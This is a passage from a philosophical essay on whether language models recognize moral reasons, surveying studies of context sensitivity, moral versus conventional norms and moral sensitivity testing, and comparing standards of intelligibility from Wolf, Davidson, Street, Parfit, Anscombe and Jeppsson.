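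The most striking result is for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024. Its probability of choosing the decent action in clear-cut scenarios, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, fell by more than 30 percent. Every kind of passage lowered this probability, even the pleasant ones, so much of the fall came from adding any text at all. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most a little over 10 percent. GPT-4.1, the one large commercial model in the study, showed no significant effect when it judged other people's behavior. Written reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

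One example of written reasoning suggests how a passage could have this influence. While choosing an action in a story about a roommate, Qwen3 4B wrote that the person might be in a bad mood after the earlier experience. It was predicting what someone in that position was *likely* to do. A foul smell is irrelevant to how a person ought to treat his roommate, but it may help predict how he will treat him. The model may have answered the wrong question without mistaking the smell for a moral reason.

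A tester could try to prevent this by asking what the person *should* do, but the word "should" can also affect the answer. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that models tend to treat statements containing such words as obligations, even advice like "You should have an umbrella when it rains." People do this too, though less strongly than models such as GPT-4o. This is another reason to use several wordings.

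The tester also has to decide which differences are irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgment. Shaw and colleagues admit they cannot guarantee that their passages are irrelevant for every purpose. Closeness is even harder to judge, since some philosophers think we owe more to our friends and others think morality should ignore friendship.

### Moral rules and conventions

A model can respond to the right feature of a situation and still misunderstand what kind of reason that feature provides. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) gives punching a boy in the face as an example of a moral transgression and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral as a conventional one. Psychologists who follow Elliot Turiel distinguish the two partly by whether the wrongness depends on an authority. Wearing a T-shirt to the funeral is fine if the bereaved family asks everyone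 to do so, but punching the boy is wrong even if a teacher permits it.

This distinction bears on grounding because an agent might track only what people forbid. Such an agent would condemn both the punch and the T-shirt, and would withdraw both complaints once someone in charge gave permission. To check for this, the tester describes each act with and without permission. Suppose a model calls the T-shirt wrong in 70 percent of answers without permission and 5 percent with it, and calls the punch wrong in 99 percent without permission and 97 percent with it. Permission lowers the figure by 65 points for the T-shirt and 2 for the punch, which is the pattern the tester hopes to see. The tester has to keep the teacher's permission separate from the boy's own consent, because consent can matter morally. If he has agreed to a boxing match, the punch may be fine.

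Published tests that ask language models about permission are hard to find, but there is related evidence. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), most models gave breaches of mere social norms an average severity of about zero, while the Grok and Meta models rated them at least as severely as people did. A low severity rating doesn't show that a model treats a norm as conventional, because moral wrongs can also be minor. Stealing a pencil is a minor wrong, but a headmaster can't make it right by announcing that other children's pencils are free to take.

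In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the distinction inside 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and other pairs that differ in etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories first rated most of the pairs. The researchers then tested individual attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They copied each head's output from one phrase to its partner and measured how much the model's answer changed.

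The attention heads that mattered most for moral judgments were about as important for the other kinds. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Yet the models could usually name the standard involved. After five example sentences, each model's preferred answer matched the human raters' category for 81 to 92 percent of the prompts.

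Shared machinery does not count against the models, since psychologists still disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment. A more worrying result is that the models seemed to make little use of the category. When Liga and colleagues removed or exchanged the internal signal for it, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by only 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models they tested this way. A model might therefore label the punch as a moral matter and the T-shirt as a matter of etiquette without the labels much affecting its verdicts. The phrases did not vary whether an authority had allowed the act, so it is unclear how these models would respond to the teacher's permission.

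### Reasons that nobody states

Psychologists have asked autistic people whether a harmful act would still be wrong if an authority permitted it, and Nathan Stout discusses the results in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*. Autistic people tend to distinguish moral rules from conventions at least as well as others do. Stout takes this as evidence that they can meet Fischer and Ravizza's condition for recognizing reasons. He then argues that a person could meet this condition and still be unable to recognize a reason that depends on an unstated possibility.

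Stout's evidence concerns counterfactual thinking. In a study by Peterson and Bowler, autistic participants did as well as others when the experimenter asked outright what would have happened if some event had not taken place. Among participants who answered correctly, 44 percent of the autistic group also passed a false-belief test, compared with 76 percent of the comparison group. In the test, a puppet puts a ball in a box and leaves, another puppet moves the ball to a basket, and the participant says where the first puppet thinks the ball is. Autistic children did better when other researchers stated the character's false belief in the story (Mary thinks her kitten is in the kitchen). Stout concludes that autistic people have difficulty coming up with the unstated possibility, but that their reasoning about it afterwards is largely unaffected.

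Stout imagines an autistic man called Adam, who meets a friend at lunch and politely asks how her brother is. Adam knows that the brother is in prison and that it is wrong to cause people pain, and he usually acts accordingly. But he can't form the thought that *he* would be ashamed in her position and would be hurt if someone raised the subject, so he doesn't see the reason to keep quiet. Stout thinks that Adam isn't to blame for hurting her, although Adam recognizes an understandable pattern of reasons.

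Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer might not notice the problem. If she asked Adam whether it is wrong to bring up something that shames a friend, he would probably say yes, but her question would have given him the thought he could not come up with at lunch.

Researchers have proposed several rival theories of autism, and Stout says that each falls short in some respect. He also cites evidence that autistic people's difficulties with moral judgment may be milder than some suppose, and he describes an impairment, not a complete inability. In Peterson and Bowler's figures, many autistic participants passed the false-belief test and about a quarter of the comparison group failed it. Adam is a character in a thought experiment and does not represent autistic people.

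A defender of Fischer and Ravizza could also say that Adam is excused because he didn't know he would hurt his friend. Ignorance is a separate excuse from lack of control, so the case wouldn't count against their account of control. Whether or not this reply works, Stout has identified a weakness in any interview, since someone can be good at judging the reasons other people state but poor at finding reasons himself.

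This question matters a great deal for language models because the person who writes a prompt usually gives the model the relevant facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call this "pre-highlighting". The writer of a moral test story keeps the details that matter, leaves out the weather and the furniture, describes what happened with verbs such as "steal" and "save", and ends with an explicit dilemma. Readers also expect a story's details to be there for a reason, so the ones that remain stand out even more.

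Kilov and colleagues compared six models with members of the public in two experiments. The first used 12 tidy stories from earlier research, and for the second they prepared 12 unpublished stories with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. In one of these, Ethan visits a home to decide whether the family can adopt a cat. He is slim and tall, it has rained, and a train passes outside. The family's three children are thin, their clothes have holes, and they try to hug him. Boxes and bags cover the floors. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. Nobody in the story says the children may need help. The question is what Ethan should do next.

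In each experiment, almost 600 people compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better identified the morally important features. Kilov and colleagues converted these choices into a score β for each model, with the public's answers at zero. The estimated chance that someone would prefer a model's answer to the human one is

1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

The table gives this chance wherever the difference from the human answers was statistically significant.

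| Model | Tidy stories | Stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The models lost their advantage on the untidy stories, and three of them did worse than people. But the differences are modest, and even the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about four comparisons in ten.

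The researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but took the first answer from each model, which favored the humans. They did this in both experiments, so it can't easily explain why the models did worse in the second. A more serious problem is that the two sets of stories have different plots. The tidy stories were also already public, and some may have been in the models' training data. To isolate the effect of irrelevant detail, the researchers would have had to add it to the same stories.

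Even in Ethan's story, the models had more help than Adam had at lunch. The prompts told them to list the morally relevant features, which implied that there were some to find. One story also mentions that a dying woman has blue hair, which may reasonably lead a cooperative reader to wonder whether her hair is important.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and much the same group of researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion about newer ones. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify the morally relevant features of 1,000 short stories. This time they asked about the same stories again with added noise: irrelevant details, an unrelated chat history or one of Shaw and colleagues' emotional passages.

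They compared the lists of features using a program that represents the meaning of each text as numbers and scores how similar two texts are, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between the clean and noisy versions ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the eight models, compared with about 0.61 for pairs of unrelated stories. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same.

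This is good evidence that recent models can still tell what a story is about when noise is added. It is weaker evidence that they still recognize every important reason, because the score averages all the features. Suppose a model lists eight features of the clean story but, in the noisy version, misses the one that should decide the case. If the other seven match at 0.86 and the closest substitute for the missing one scores 0.61, the average is still 0.83.

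The stories were also unusually clear. The researchers scored them with a dictionary of moral words and favored the highest-scoring ones, so the reasons were probably still easy to spot after the noise was added. The eight models continued to recognize prominently stated reasons. They may also be good at finding unstated ones, but this experiment was not a strong test of that.

A stronger test could use Adam's lunch in three versions:

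1. The narrator says that a question about the brother would hurt Adam's friend, and the model judges whether Adam should ask it.
2. The narrator says only that the brother is in prison, and the model judges the same question.
3. The prison sentence comes up once in a long account of Adam's week, and the model has to suggest some friendly questions for lunch.

A model that objects to the question in the first two versions might still suggest "How is your brother?" in the third. The tester should ask whether that was a good suggestion. If the model immediately identifies the problem, it can recognize the reason when asked but did not apply it on its own. An ordinary interview about right and wrong would have made it look more perceptive than it is.

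### What a model can know from text

A broader objection is that a language model has no contact with reality, because it learned from text. It has never seen a wound or felt the cold. On this view, it has learned that the words "bleeding" and "ambulance" often appear close together, but not what either word refers to.

The main reply is that Fischer and Ravizza require only *minimal* grounding. People also learn a great deal from words. A judge who has never been to sea can decide fairly who was to blame for a shipwreck by reading statements from the crew, who saw the storm. A model's training text likewise comes largely from people who have seen wounds and felt the cold. If grounding means getting things roughly right, the tester can check whether a model knows that tap water is safe for people over seventy without first settling how the model learned this.

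The objector may answer that the judge has been wet and frightened and draws on those experiences when she reads the statements, whereas the model has only the statements. This answer is strongest against the normative reading, since perhaps nobody can see why pain is a reason without having felt any. But Fischer and Ravizza did not object that Mele's emotionless beings would be unable to recognize moral reasons. Anyone who thinks that recognizing a moral reason requires feeling is proposing a stricter condition than theirs.

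Some models now accept images as well as text. Shaw and colleagues showed two small models images, such as beautiful scenery or garbage, before asking a moral question. The images generally affected the answers less than the written passages did. Images give a model another source of information about the world, but in this experiment the researchers still chose them.

The objection has more force when it concerns the facts of a particular situation. Suppose a user writes that his neighbor has agreed to lend him her car, and asks whether it is all right to take it. The model says yes, which is sensible given the story, but the neighbor may not have agreed. People can be lied to as well, but a person could ask the neighbor, whereas a model in a typical moral test has only the prompt. In their 2026 paper, Kilov and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that good reasoning about cases in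 text does not establish moral competence in practice.

Verdicts on written scenarios can therefore show, at most, that a model recognizes reasons when the description is accurate. To find out whether it would notice that the description might be wrong, the tester has to let it investigate, for example by messaging the neighbor before it answers. Kilov and colleagues came closer to this in 2025 by asking what further information would help. On the untidy stories, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered that question better than people did, but was worse at picking out the morally important features.

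## Whose understanding sets the standard

A language model could read every story accurately and give orderly verdicts, yet still weigh considerations in a way that baffles the people who read its answers. Such a model might have no pattern of reasons, or it might have one that people can't follow. Which conclusion we should draw depends on the standard of intelligibility, meaning the viewpoint from which someone judges whether a pattern of recognized reasons makes sense.

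As a compromise, Fischer and Ravizza have a sane outsider judge the pattern while allowing for the agent's values and beliefs. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* quotes their definition, in which the pattern is judged "from some perspective that takes into account subjective features of the agent". The word "some" leaves open which perspective counts. If any perspective counts, the agent's own does too, and most people make sense to themselves. If it has to be a sane outsider's, the standard depends on what counts as sane.

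The outsider also has clearer instructions about beliefs than about values. She can reject Edwina's belief that only people in Yankees caps feel pain, because it is false. But suppose Edwina knows that everyone feels pain and cares more about people in Yankees caps. An outsider who takes that value into account can understand all of Edwina's choices. If she refuses, she needs to explain why she made allowances for the man who keeps the Sabbath.

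### What a community accepts as a reason

One way to judge Edwina's reasons is to ask what the people around her would accept as a justification. The outsider then speaks for a moral community, and nobody in it would accept "he wasn't wearing a cap" as an excuse for leaving Edward without help. The best argument for this standard comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work on rules. When a shared practice sets the standard, Edwina can be mistaken. If whatever seemed right to her were right, she couldn't be, and it would be hard to see what she was recognizing.

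Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this idea to language models. In Fenoglio's view, people are responsible for all the norms in a conversation with a model. They decide whether its output is correct, answer for the consequences, and give the output whatever standing it has. To make a real commitment, a speaker must occupy a position in which others can challenge her, sanction her and stop taking her word for things. Fenoglio concludes that no behavior could show that a model occupies such a position, but leaves open whether future institutions could create one for it.

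If Fenoglio is right, giving many sensible verdicts would not make a model a participant in moral life. But receptivity is a capacity, and someone can have it without being a participant. A judge who retires to a desert island has nobody left to challenge her, yet she can still see why it would be cruel to torment a bird. Fenoglio could reply that the judge learned this among other people. That reply is about where her capacity came from, and a model's training text also came from other people.

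A more serious difficulty is that communities have often misjudged who makes sense. According to *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025), philosophers have typically described neurological disability, including madness and addiction, as a full or partial absence of responsible agency. Also, when a community shares a terrible practice, its members will find the one person who objects to it very strange.

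### Sanity and access to the good

Susan Wolf's standard does not depend on what a community accepts. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), she argued that a responsible person must be sane, in an unusual sense of the word. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010) quotes her main example, JoJo, the favorite son of a sadistic dictator. He grows up admiring his father, and as an adult he sends people to the torture chamber on a whim. When he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, his answer is a resounding yes.

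JoJo is not hard to understand. Sons often copy their fathers, and his father's courtiers could probably predict his moods. Wolf nevertheless doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*, quotes her later description of the ability such people lack, "to see and appreciate the world for what it is". They cannot guide their conduct by what Wolf calls the True and the Good.

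The case for Wolf's standard is that it is fair to blame someone for ignoring a reason only if she could have seen it. Our being able to follow her thinking does not show that she could, and neither does other people's agreement with her. Wolf thinks that the slaveowners of the 1850s and the Nazis of the 1930s were less than fully responsible for much the same reason as JoJo, although their societies agreed with them.

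Testers have no agreed list of what is truly good, a problem Wolf tries to limit. In *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, a review of her book *Freedom within Reason*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) explain that she needs only a modest kind of objectivity, on which some values are better than others by a standard that is neither arbitrary nor up to the agent. She also accepts what she calls normative pluralism, the view that reason rules out some values but often leaves more than one right course of action. A model that gave loyalty more weight than its tester does could therefore still have access to the good. Wolf says an agent must see the reasons there are clearly enough for the purposes at hand, but someone still has to decide how clear that is.

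Many people don't share her intuition about JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker asked students to rate how blameworthy he was from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "somewhat". The average was 5.8 when the story left out his childhood and 4.77 when it described his upbringing in a country cut off from the outside world. Even then, some of the blame may have come from students not believing the story. When the two philosophers had described the case to students before, those students found it very hard to accept that JoJo could fail to see that torture is wrong.

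### Understanding as finding agreement

Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that we can't understand anyone without finding her largely right by our own standards. This is his principle of charity. Suppose a stranger who speaks an unknown language says "blick" whenever it rains. We guess that "blick" means rain because we assume she has noticed the weather and believes what she sees. If we assumed she was usually mistaken, "blick" could mean anything. We have to agree with her about a great deal before we can identify any disagreement.

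If this is right, it makes little sense to imagine a creature with a rich set of reasons that are all foreign to us, because we would have no grounds for attributing any reasons to it. This may be the best argument for a human standard. Other defenders of a human standard say that it is the right one to use, whereas Davidson's argument implies that it is the only one we have.

However, the argument moves from what we could find out about a creature to what is true of it. Visitors from another planet might interpret people charitably by the visitors' own standards, find almost nothing to agree with, and report that humans have no reasons for anything they do. We would think the visitors had reached the limits of their own understanding, and our failure to understand them does not seem to prove any more than that.

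Charity also allows for some strange values, because it applies to a person's outlook as a whole. Edwina eats when she is hungry, looks before crossing the road and knows her neighbors' names. An interpreter who shares this much with her can safely attribute one bizarre value to her. Charity gives us grounds for saying that Edwina has reasons, but it doesn't show that a Yankees cap is a good reason.

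A language model is easy to interpret charitably because it writes in our language, but this can make it look more like us than it is. If a model calls an act "wrong" when nobody else would object to it, an interpreter could conclude either that the model has an odd value or that it uses "wrong" to mean something like "unusual". To decide, she would have to see how it uses the word in other cases.

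### Coherence and prediction

The philosopher Sharon Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on the values it happens to start with. On her view, a pattern makes sense if it fits together by the agent's own standards, even if the agent's values don't resemble ours. The argument is that evolution and upbringing have made people care about their children and dislike pain, and a creature with a different history might find those concerns as odd as we find its own. If we insist that it share ours, we may be treating an accident of our history as a rule of reason.

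The usual objection to Street's view is the case of an imaginary Caligula who loves torturing people and is perfectly coherent about it. None of his other values count against torture, so on her view he may have no reason to stop. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), Street answers partly by separating the reasons a person has overall from strictly moral reasons, about which our intuitions may mislead us. Even if this answer saves her theory of reasons, it does not show that Caligula meets Fischer and Ravizza's condition, which requires receptivity to moral reasons in particular.

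Using coherence as the standard also lets back in the patterns that Fischer and Ravizza wanted to exclude, since Edwina can be entirely consistent about caps and a model can be just as consistent about nationality.

A still weaker standard requires only that an outsider can predict the agent's judgments, whether or not the outsider sees any point in them. This standard is appealing because anyone can check a prediction, and nobody's sympathies affect the result. But predictability doesn't show that an agent responds to reasons, since people can also predict the tides.

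*Psychosis and Intelligibility* (Jeppsson, 2021) retells a case from a 1950s mental hospital in which a nurse could predict and even control a patient's behavior without understanding him. The patient had not spoken for nineteen years when the nurse noticed him looking at a pack of chewing gum. The nurse gave him gum when he looked at it, later only when he moved his lips, and finally only when he asked for it aloud. The method worked, and it would have worked in much the same way on a dog. The nurse didn't need to know the patient's reasons for staying silent, which may have been excellent.

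### Pain on a future Tuesday

Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* contains a test of whether coherence is enough. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures like anyone else, except that he doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, he knows that the pain will be his, and when Tuesday comes he hates it as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks he is plainly irrational.

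Yet his choices are very orderly. If we made the Wednesday operation gradually more painful, he would object to it more and more, but he would remain indifferent to the Tuesday operation however painful we made it. We could predict every plan he made by giving his pain no weight on Tuesdays and full weight on every other day.

The choice of day is what makes this odd. People who disregard the future in general are familiar, even if we may think them foolish. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff and doesn't care that he might end up in a wheelchair.

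Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Richard Chappell sets out her argument and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street points out that if the man's attitude changes at midnight, he works against himself, booking the agonizing operation on Monday and trying to cancel it on Tuesday. So she imagines a more coherent version, called Indy, who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. Perhaps because of a peculiar evolutionary history, he spends every Tuesday as calm and detached as a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. Street argues that Indy doesn't seem so irrational once we picture him in detail.

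Chappell replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If we locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preferences follow the change in how pain affects him, not the day of the week.

Chappell separates the two by offering Indy a choice. A machine can give him either intense suffering on Tuesday, with his usual detachment switched off, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is reasonable, but he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent to suffering just because it falls on a Tuesday, and he looks as irrational as Parfit's original man.

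Someone testing a model can learn from the exchange without taking a side in it. If the model gives strange weight to some consideration, that consideration may be a stand-in for something sensible, as Tuesday is for Indy. She can find out by testing cases where only one of the two is present.

Defenders of coherence might try to exclude the Tuesday man without relying on our intuitions about Tuesdays. For such cases, the philosopher David Sobel proposes the principle that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring it about. Parfit's man will want relief when Tuesday comes, so he has a reason to arrange for it now. The principle doesn't affect Indy, who won't want relief.

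Shemmer rejects Sobel's principle. Sobel defends it by saying that a person who follows it serves her own concerns, but that defense works only if her future concerns already count, which is the point in dispute. The principle also has odd results. If you will one day lose your love of books and live only for money, it seems to give you a reason to start helping that future miser get rich. Street and some others think that future agony need not give you any reason now, while Shemmer thinks that future reasons only sometimes count in the present. So even people who agree that coherence is the right standard disagree about whether the Tuesday man meets it.

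### A saucer of mud

In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. She thinks a listener who took him seriously would look for some way the mud seemed good to him. He might see it as a symbol, enjoy it, or like having something of his own. If he rejected every suggestion and insisted that he just happened to want it, the listener would no longer understand what he meant by "want".

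In a passage that *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes, Anscombe says that the good a man who wants mud sees in it may be there only in his imagination, but it "must really be one of the many forms of good". If he thinks that mud will cure his arthritis, he is mistaken about mud, but his wish makes sense because health is a genuine good. If he says that the point of having mud is that it is mud, we cannot understand why he wants it.

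This requirement is easier to meet than Wolf's. JoJo enjoys power, and most people can see something attractive in power, so his desires are intelligible by Anscombe's test, although Wolf would not call him sane. It is harder to meet than coherence, since a man could consistently want saucers of mud for fifty years. It also explains what is wrong with Edwina when she has no false beliefs. If she saw Yankees fans as her people, we would understand her loyalty even if we disapproved of it. If the cap is just a cap to her, her concern for it is as unintelligible as the desire for mud.

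The weakness of Anscombe's test is that it relies on our list of the forms of good, which might be incomplete. Someone who had never heard music might ask why people sit in silence for two hours while others scrape strings with horsehair. The answer "It's beautiful" would not help him much, but he would be wrong to conclude that the concertgoers were making no sense.

### Psychosis from the inside

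Sofia Jeppsson, a philosopher who has experienced psychosis, argues that outsiders give up on understanding it too soon. She calls something fully intelligible to you when you have a good grasp of what it was like for the other person and what reasons, if any, they had. Intelligibility comes in degrees and varies from one observer to another. In one of her examples, Tom spends days hunting for tickets to a football match. Anna, also a fan, understands him completely. Suzy has no interest in sports but loves science fiction, and she tells herself that football must be to Tom what science fiction is to her.

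Jeppsson then describes two ways in which psychotic thought can have more order than an outsider sees. Ordinary people rely on what philosophers call bedrock, the many beliefs they never question, such as that they have a body and that tables don't think. Most strange ideas seem absurd because they conflict with these beliefs. Someone who loses confidence in the bedrock loses their reason for rejecting those ideas.

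At one time, Jeppsson's experience switched back and forth between normal and bizarre, and her psychiatrist tried to persuade her that the normal experiences were the true ones. She noticed that every argument he gave already assumed that conclusion. Philosophical skeptics have made the same complaint for centuries without being called unintelligible.

Her second explanation concerns reasoning. She might see an odd old car like the one her gym teacher drove. It reminds her of football, which the teacher often made the class play, and football reminds her of her friend Tom. Usually she knows that this is only a chain of associations. As psychosis sets in, the same chain can feel like an argument, and the car can seem like evidence that Tom is planning something. An outsider who hears only that an old car means trouble from Tom will see no connection, but will be able to follow the steps once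 she hears them, even though they won't convince her.

Jeppsson recommends that we assume *hypothetical* intelligibility, meaning that we could understand the other person if we knew more or had lived through something similar. We make this assumption about strangers all the time. In *Striving to Make Sense*, a commentary on Jeppsson's paper, Kennett adds that we tend to drop this assumption when someone seems very alien, and then to treat her as a malfunctioning brain. Kennett thinks this is disrespectful because people in psychosis, like every agent, are still trying to make sense of themselves and their situation.

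Jeppsson relies largely on her own experience and says that others may have had a different one. She also says that intelligibility and moral responsibility don't always go together. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, her suspicion of Tom might be comprehensible without being grounded in reality, because the car is not in fact evidence of anything about him.

Most of Jeppsson's reasons for making the effort to understand people are about the harm they suffer when others write them off, including lost friendships, abuse and stigma. Those reasons extend to language models only if a model can suffer such harm. But even if it can't, you learn little from failing to see a pattern until you have asked about the missing steps. Jeppsson also warns against the opposite mistake of thinking you understand someone when you don't. That mistake is easy to make with a model, which can produce a fluent explanation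 for nearly any verdict.

### An orderly but strange model

Suppose the answers of an invented model, Model E, favor letting things finish. Nadia finds the injured stranger again, and this time her phone works, but it is counting aloud to 1,000. She started the count by accident, and nobody wants to hear it. She has to stop the count to call for help, and she does. Was it all right for her to stop it? The table shows how often Model E's answer is yes.

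| Count has reached | Scraped palms | Sprained ankle | Broken leg | Heavy bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

These figures come from the formula

log( p / (1 − p) ) = 1 + 1.5s − 5c

where *s* is the severity of the injury, from 0 to 3, and *c* is the fraction of the count that the phone has completed. Suppose the same two weights also predict Model E's verdicts on new stories about unread lists and unwatched sprinklers, and that they stay the same from month to month.

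Model E has no reversals. Its approval of stopping a count always rises with the severity of the injury and always falls as the count advances. But it approves of stopping an early count for a sprained ankle more often than stopping a late one for a man who is bleeding heavily.

| Standard | Does the pattern make sense? |
|---|---|
| Shared practice | No. Nobody would accept an unwanted count as an excuse for delaying help. |
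| Access to the good | Probably not. Normative pluralism allows for different priorities, but hardly for this one. |
| Charity | Mostly. Model E agrees with people about so much that an interpreter can attribute one odd value to it. |
| Coherence | Yes, unless the weight given to the count conflicts with something else the model accepts. |
| Prediction | Yes. |

Fischer and Ravizza's compromise gives no clear result. If the outsider treats finishing things as one of Model E's values, she can follow every verdict. If she doesn't think a model has values, she has none to take into account, and the count makes no more sense to her as a reason than the Yankees cap.

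Before she decides, she should look for the missing steps, as Jeppsson would advise. Model E may be responding to the lost progress, so she can add that the phone will resume from the same number after the call. Or it may be responding to the possibility that someone is waiting to hear the end, so she can say more firmly that nobody is. If either change removes the effect, the count was standing in for something else, as Tuesdays were for Indy.

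Even if neither change makes any difference, she could still understand Model E a little by analogy, as Suzy understands Tom. Many people can't bear to leave a jigsaw puzzle with one piece missing, though they would leave it to help a man with a broken leg.

### Too human or too formal

People applying human standards have mistaken difference for incapacity before, and the mistake can be cruel. Jeppsson recalls a largely autobiographical novel by Janet Frame, who spent years in mental institutions in New Zealand. While Frame lived in one of the better wards, she believed what she had heard about the patients in the worst one, that they were too insane to notice how badly the staff treated them. She learned that this was false when the hospital moved her there.

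A tester could make a less cruel version of this mistake with a model. Suppose the model gave a stranger's pain as much weight as a friend's, or counted the suffering of shrimp. Many people would find its verdicts peculiar, but some moral philosophers would find them admirable. If the tester required the model to weigh reasons as most people do, she would mark it down for disagreeing with her and report that it couldn't recognize reasons.

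If she required only coherence or predictability, she would have to pass Edwina, Caligula and the Tuesday man. She would also no longer be measuring receptivity, which Fischer and Ravizza define as the capacity to recognize the reasons *there are*. Nobody can recognize a reason that doesn't exist. To say that Model E missed a sufficient reason when it told Nadia to let the phone keep counting, we have to hold that a broken leg matters more than the number 1,000, and checking for coherence or predictability can't establish that.

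So a standard needs some content, but perhaps not much. Fischer and Ravizza ask for a *minimally* comprehensible pattern, which could be read as requiring sensible judgments only in the clearest cases. A model would have to treat reasons such as severe pain and danger to life as outweighing trivial considerations. It could pass however odd its other judgments about reasons were.

By this test, Model E's strange weight counts against the model because the weight is so large. If the weight on the count were −0.5 instead of −5, approval of stopping for the broken leg would fall only from 0.98 to 0.97 as the count went from 100 to 900. The model would still give finishing things a weight that nobody could explain, but that weight would hardly ever get in the way of helping anyone. The same would be true of the man with his saucer of mud if he reliably put it down when a child fell into the river.

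This suggests, tentatively, that a pattern people can't follow can still be a pattern of reasons if it also includes the plain reasons they can follow and gives them enough weight. The answer still depends on human judgment, because people have to say which cases are clear. Although they will agree about Nadia's phone, many people in 1850 would not have agreed about slavery.

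## People, experts and other models as judges of the pattern

If people decide whether a pattern makes sense, the result depends on who they are and how well they judge. Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who is sane and well informed, but real interviewers need to be tested on cases where the right answer is already known. A good judge would reach the same conclusion about the same verdicts a week later and would not be swayed by a model's polished prose.

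### Ordinary people

Someone who understands a pattern should be able to predict some of the answers she hasn't seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people making similar predictions. In each, a person estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

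People sometimes revised their expectations of a model in ways that would have been safe if they were judging a person but were wrong for the model. Those who saw a correct answer about David Hume's theory of morality became more confident that the model could say which of two acts was clearly wrong, stabbing a man or taking away a son's games because he had skipped school. Llama-2 70B answered the Hume question correctly but got the question about the two acts wrong.

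Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to imitate people's revisions and compared the resulting beliefs with the performance of eight models. The beliefs fitted GPT-4 best when a user would rely on any answer that seemed more than 50 percent likely to be right, and worst when the user demanded 99 percent. At 99 percent, however, all eight models scored about the same (0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1). The models are now old, and the study concerned correct answers, not moral verdicts.

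In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a factual yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up. They were right 61.4 percent of the time overall. Their accuracy was 82 percent when the follow-up only replaced a word such as "all" with "some", but fell to 36 percent, worse than chance, when it reversed an assumption in the original question.

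Many volunteers expected the model to repeat its first answer. This prediction works well when the two questions are nearly the same, so a high score can be easy to get. A tester should therefore compare each judge with a rule that copies the model's verdict on the most similar scenario.

### What a good explanation does to a judge

After the volunteers read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. With 700 predictions in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points even if every prediction was independent, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth describe volunteers who abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

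People also rate models' moral prose highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

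In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of undergraduates. The ratings may be deserved, but *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that paper, argues that they reflect the writing.

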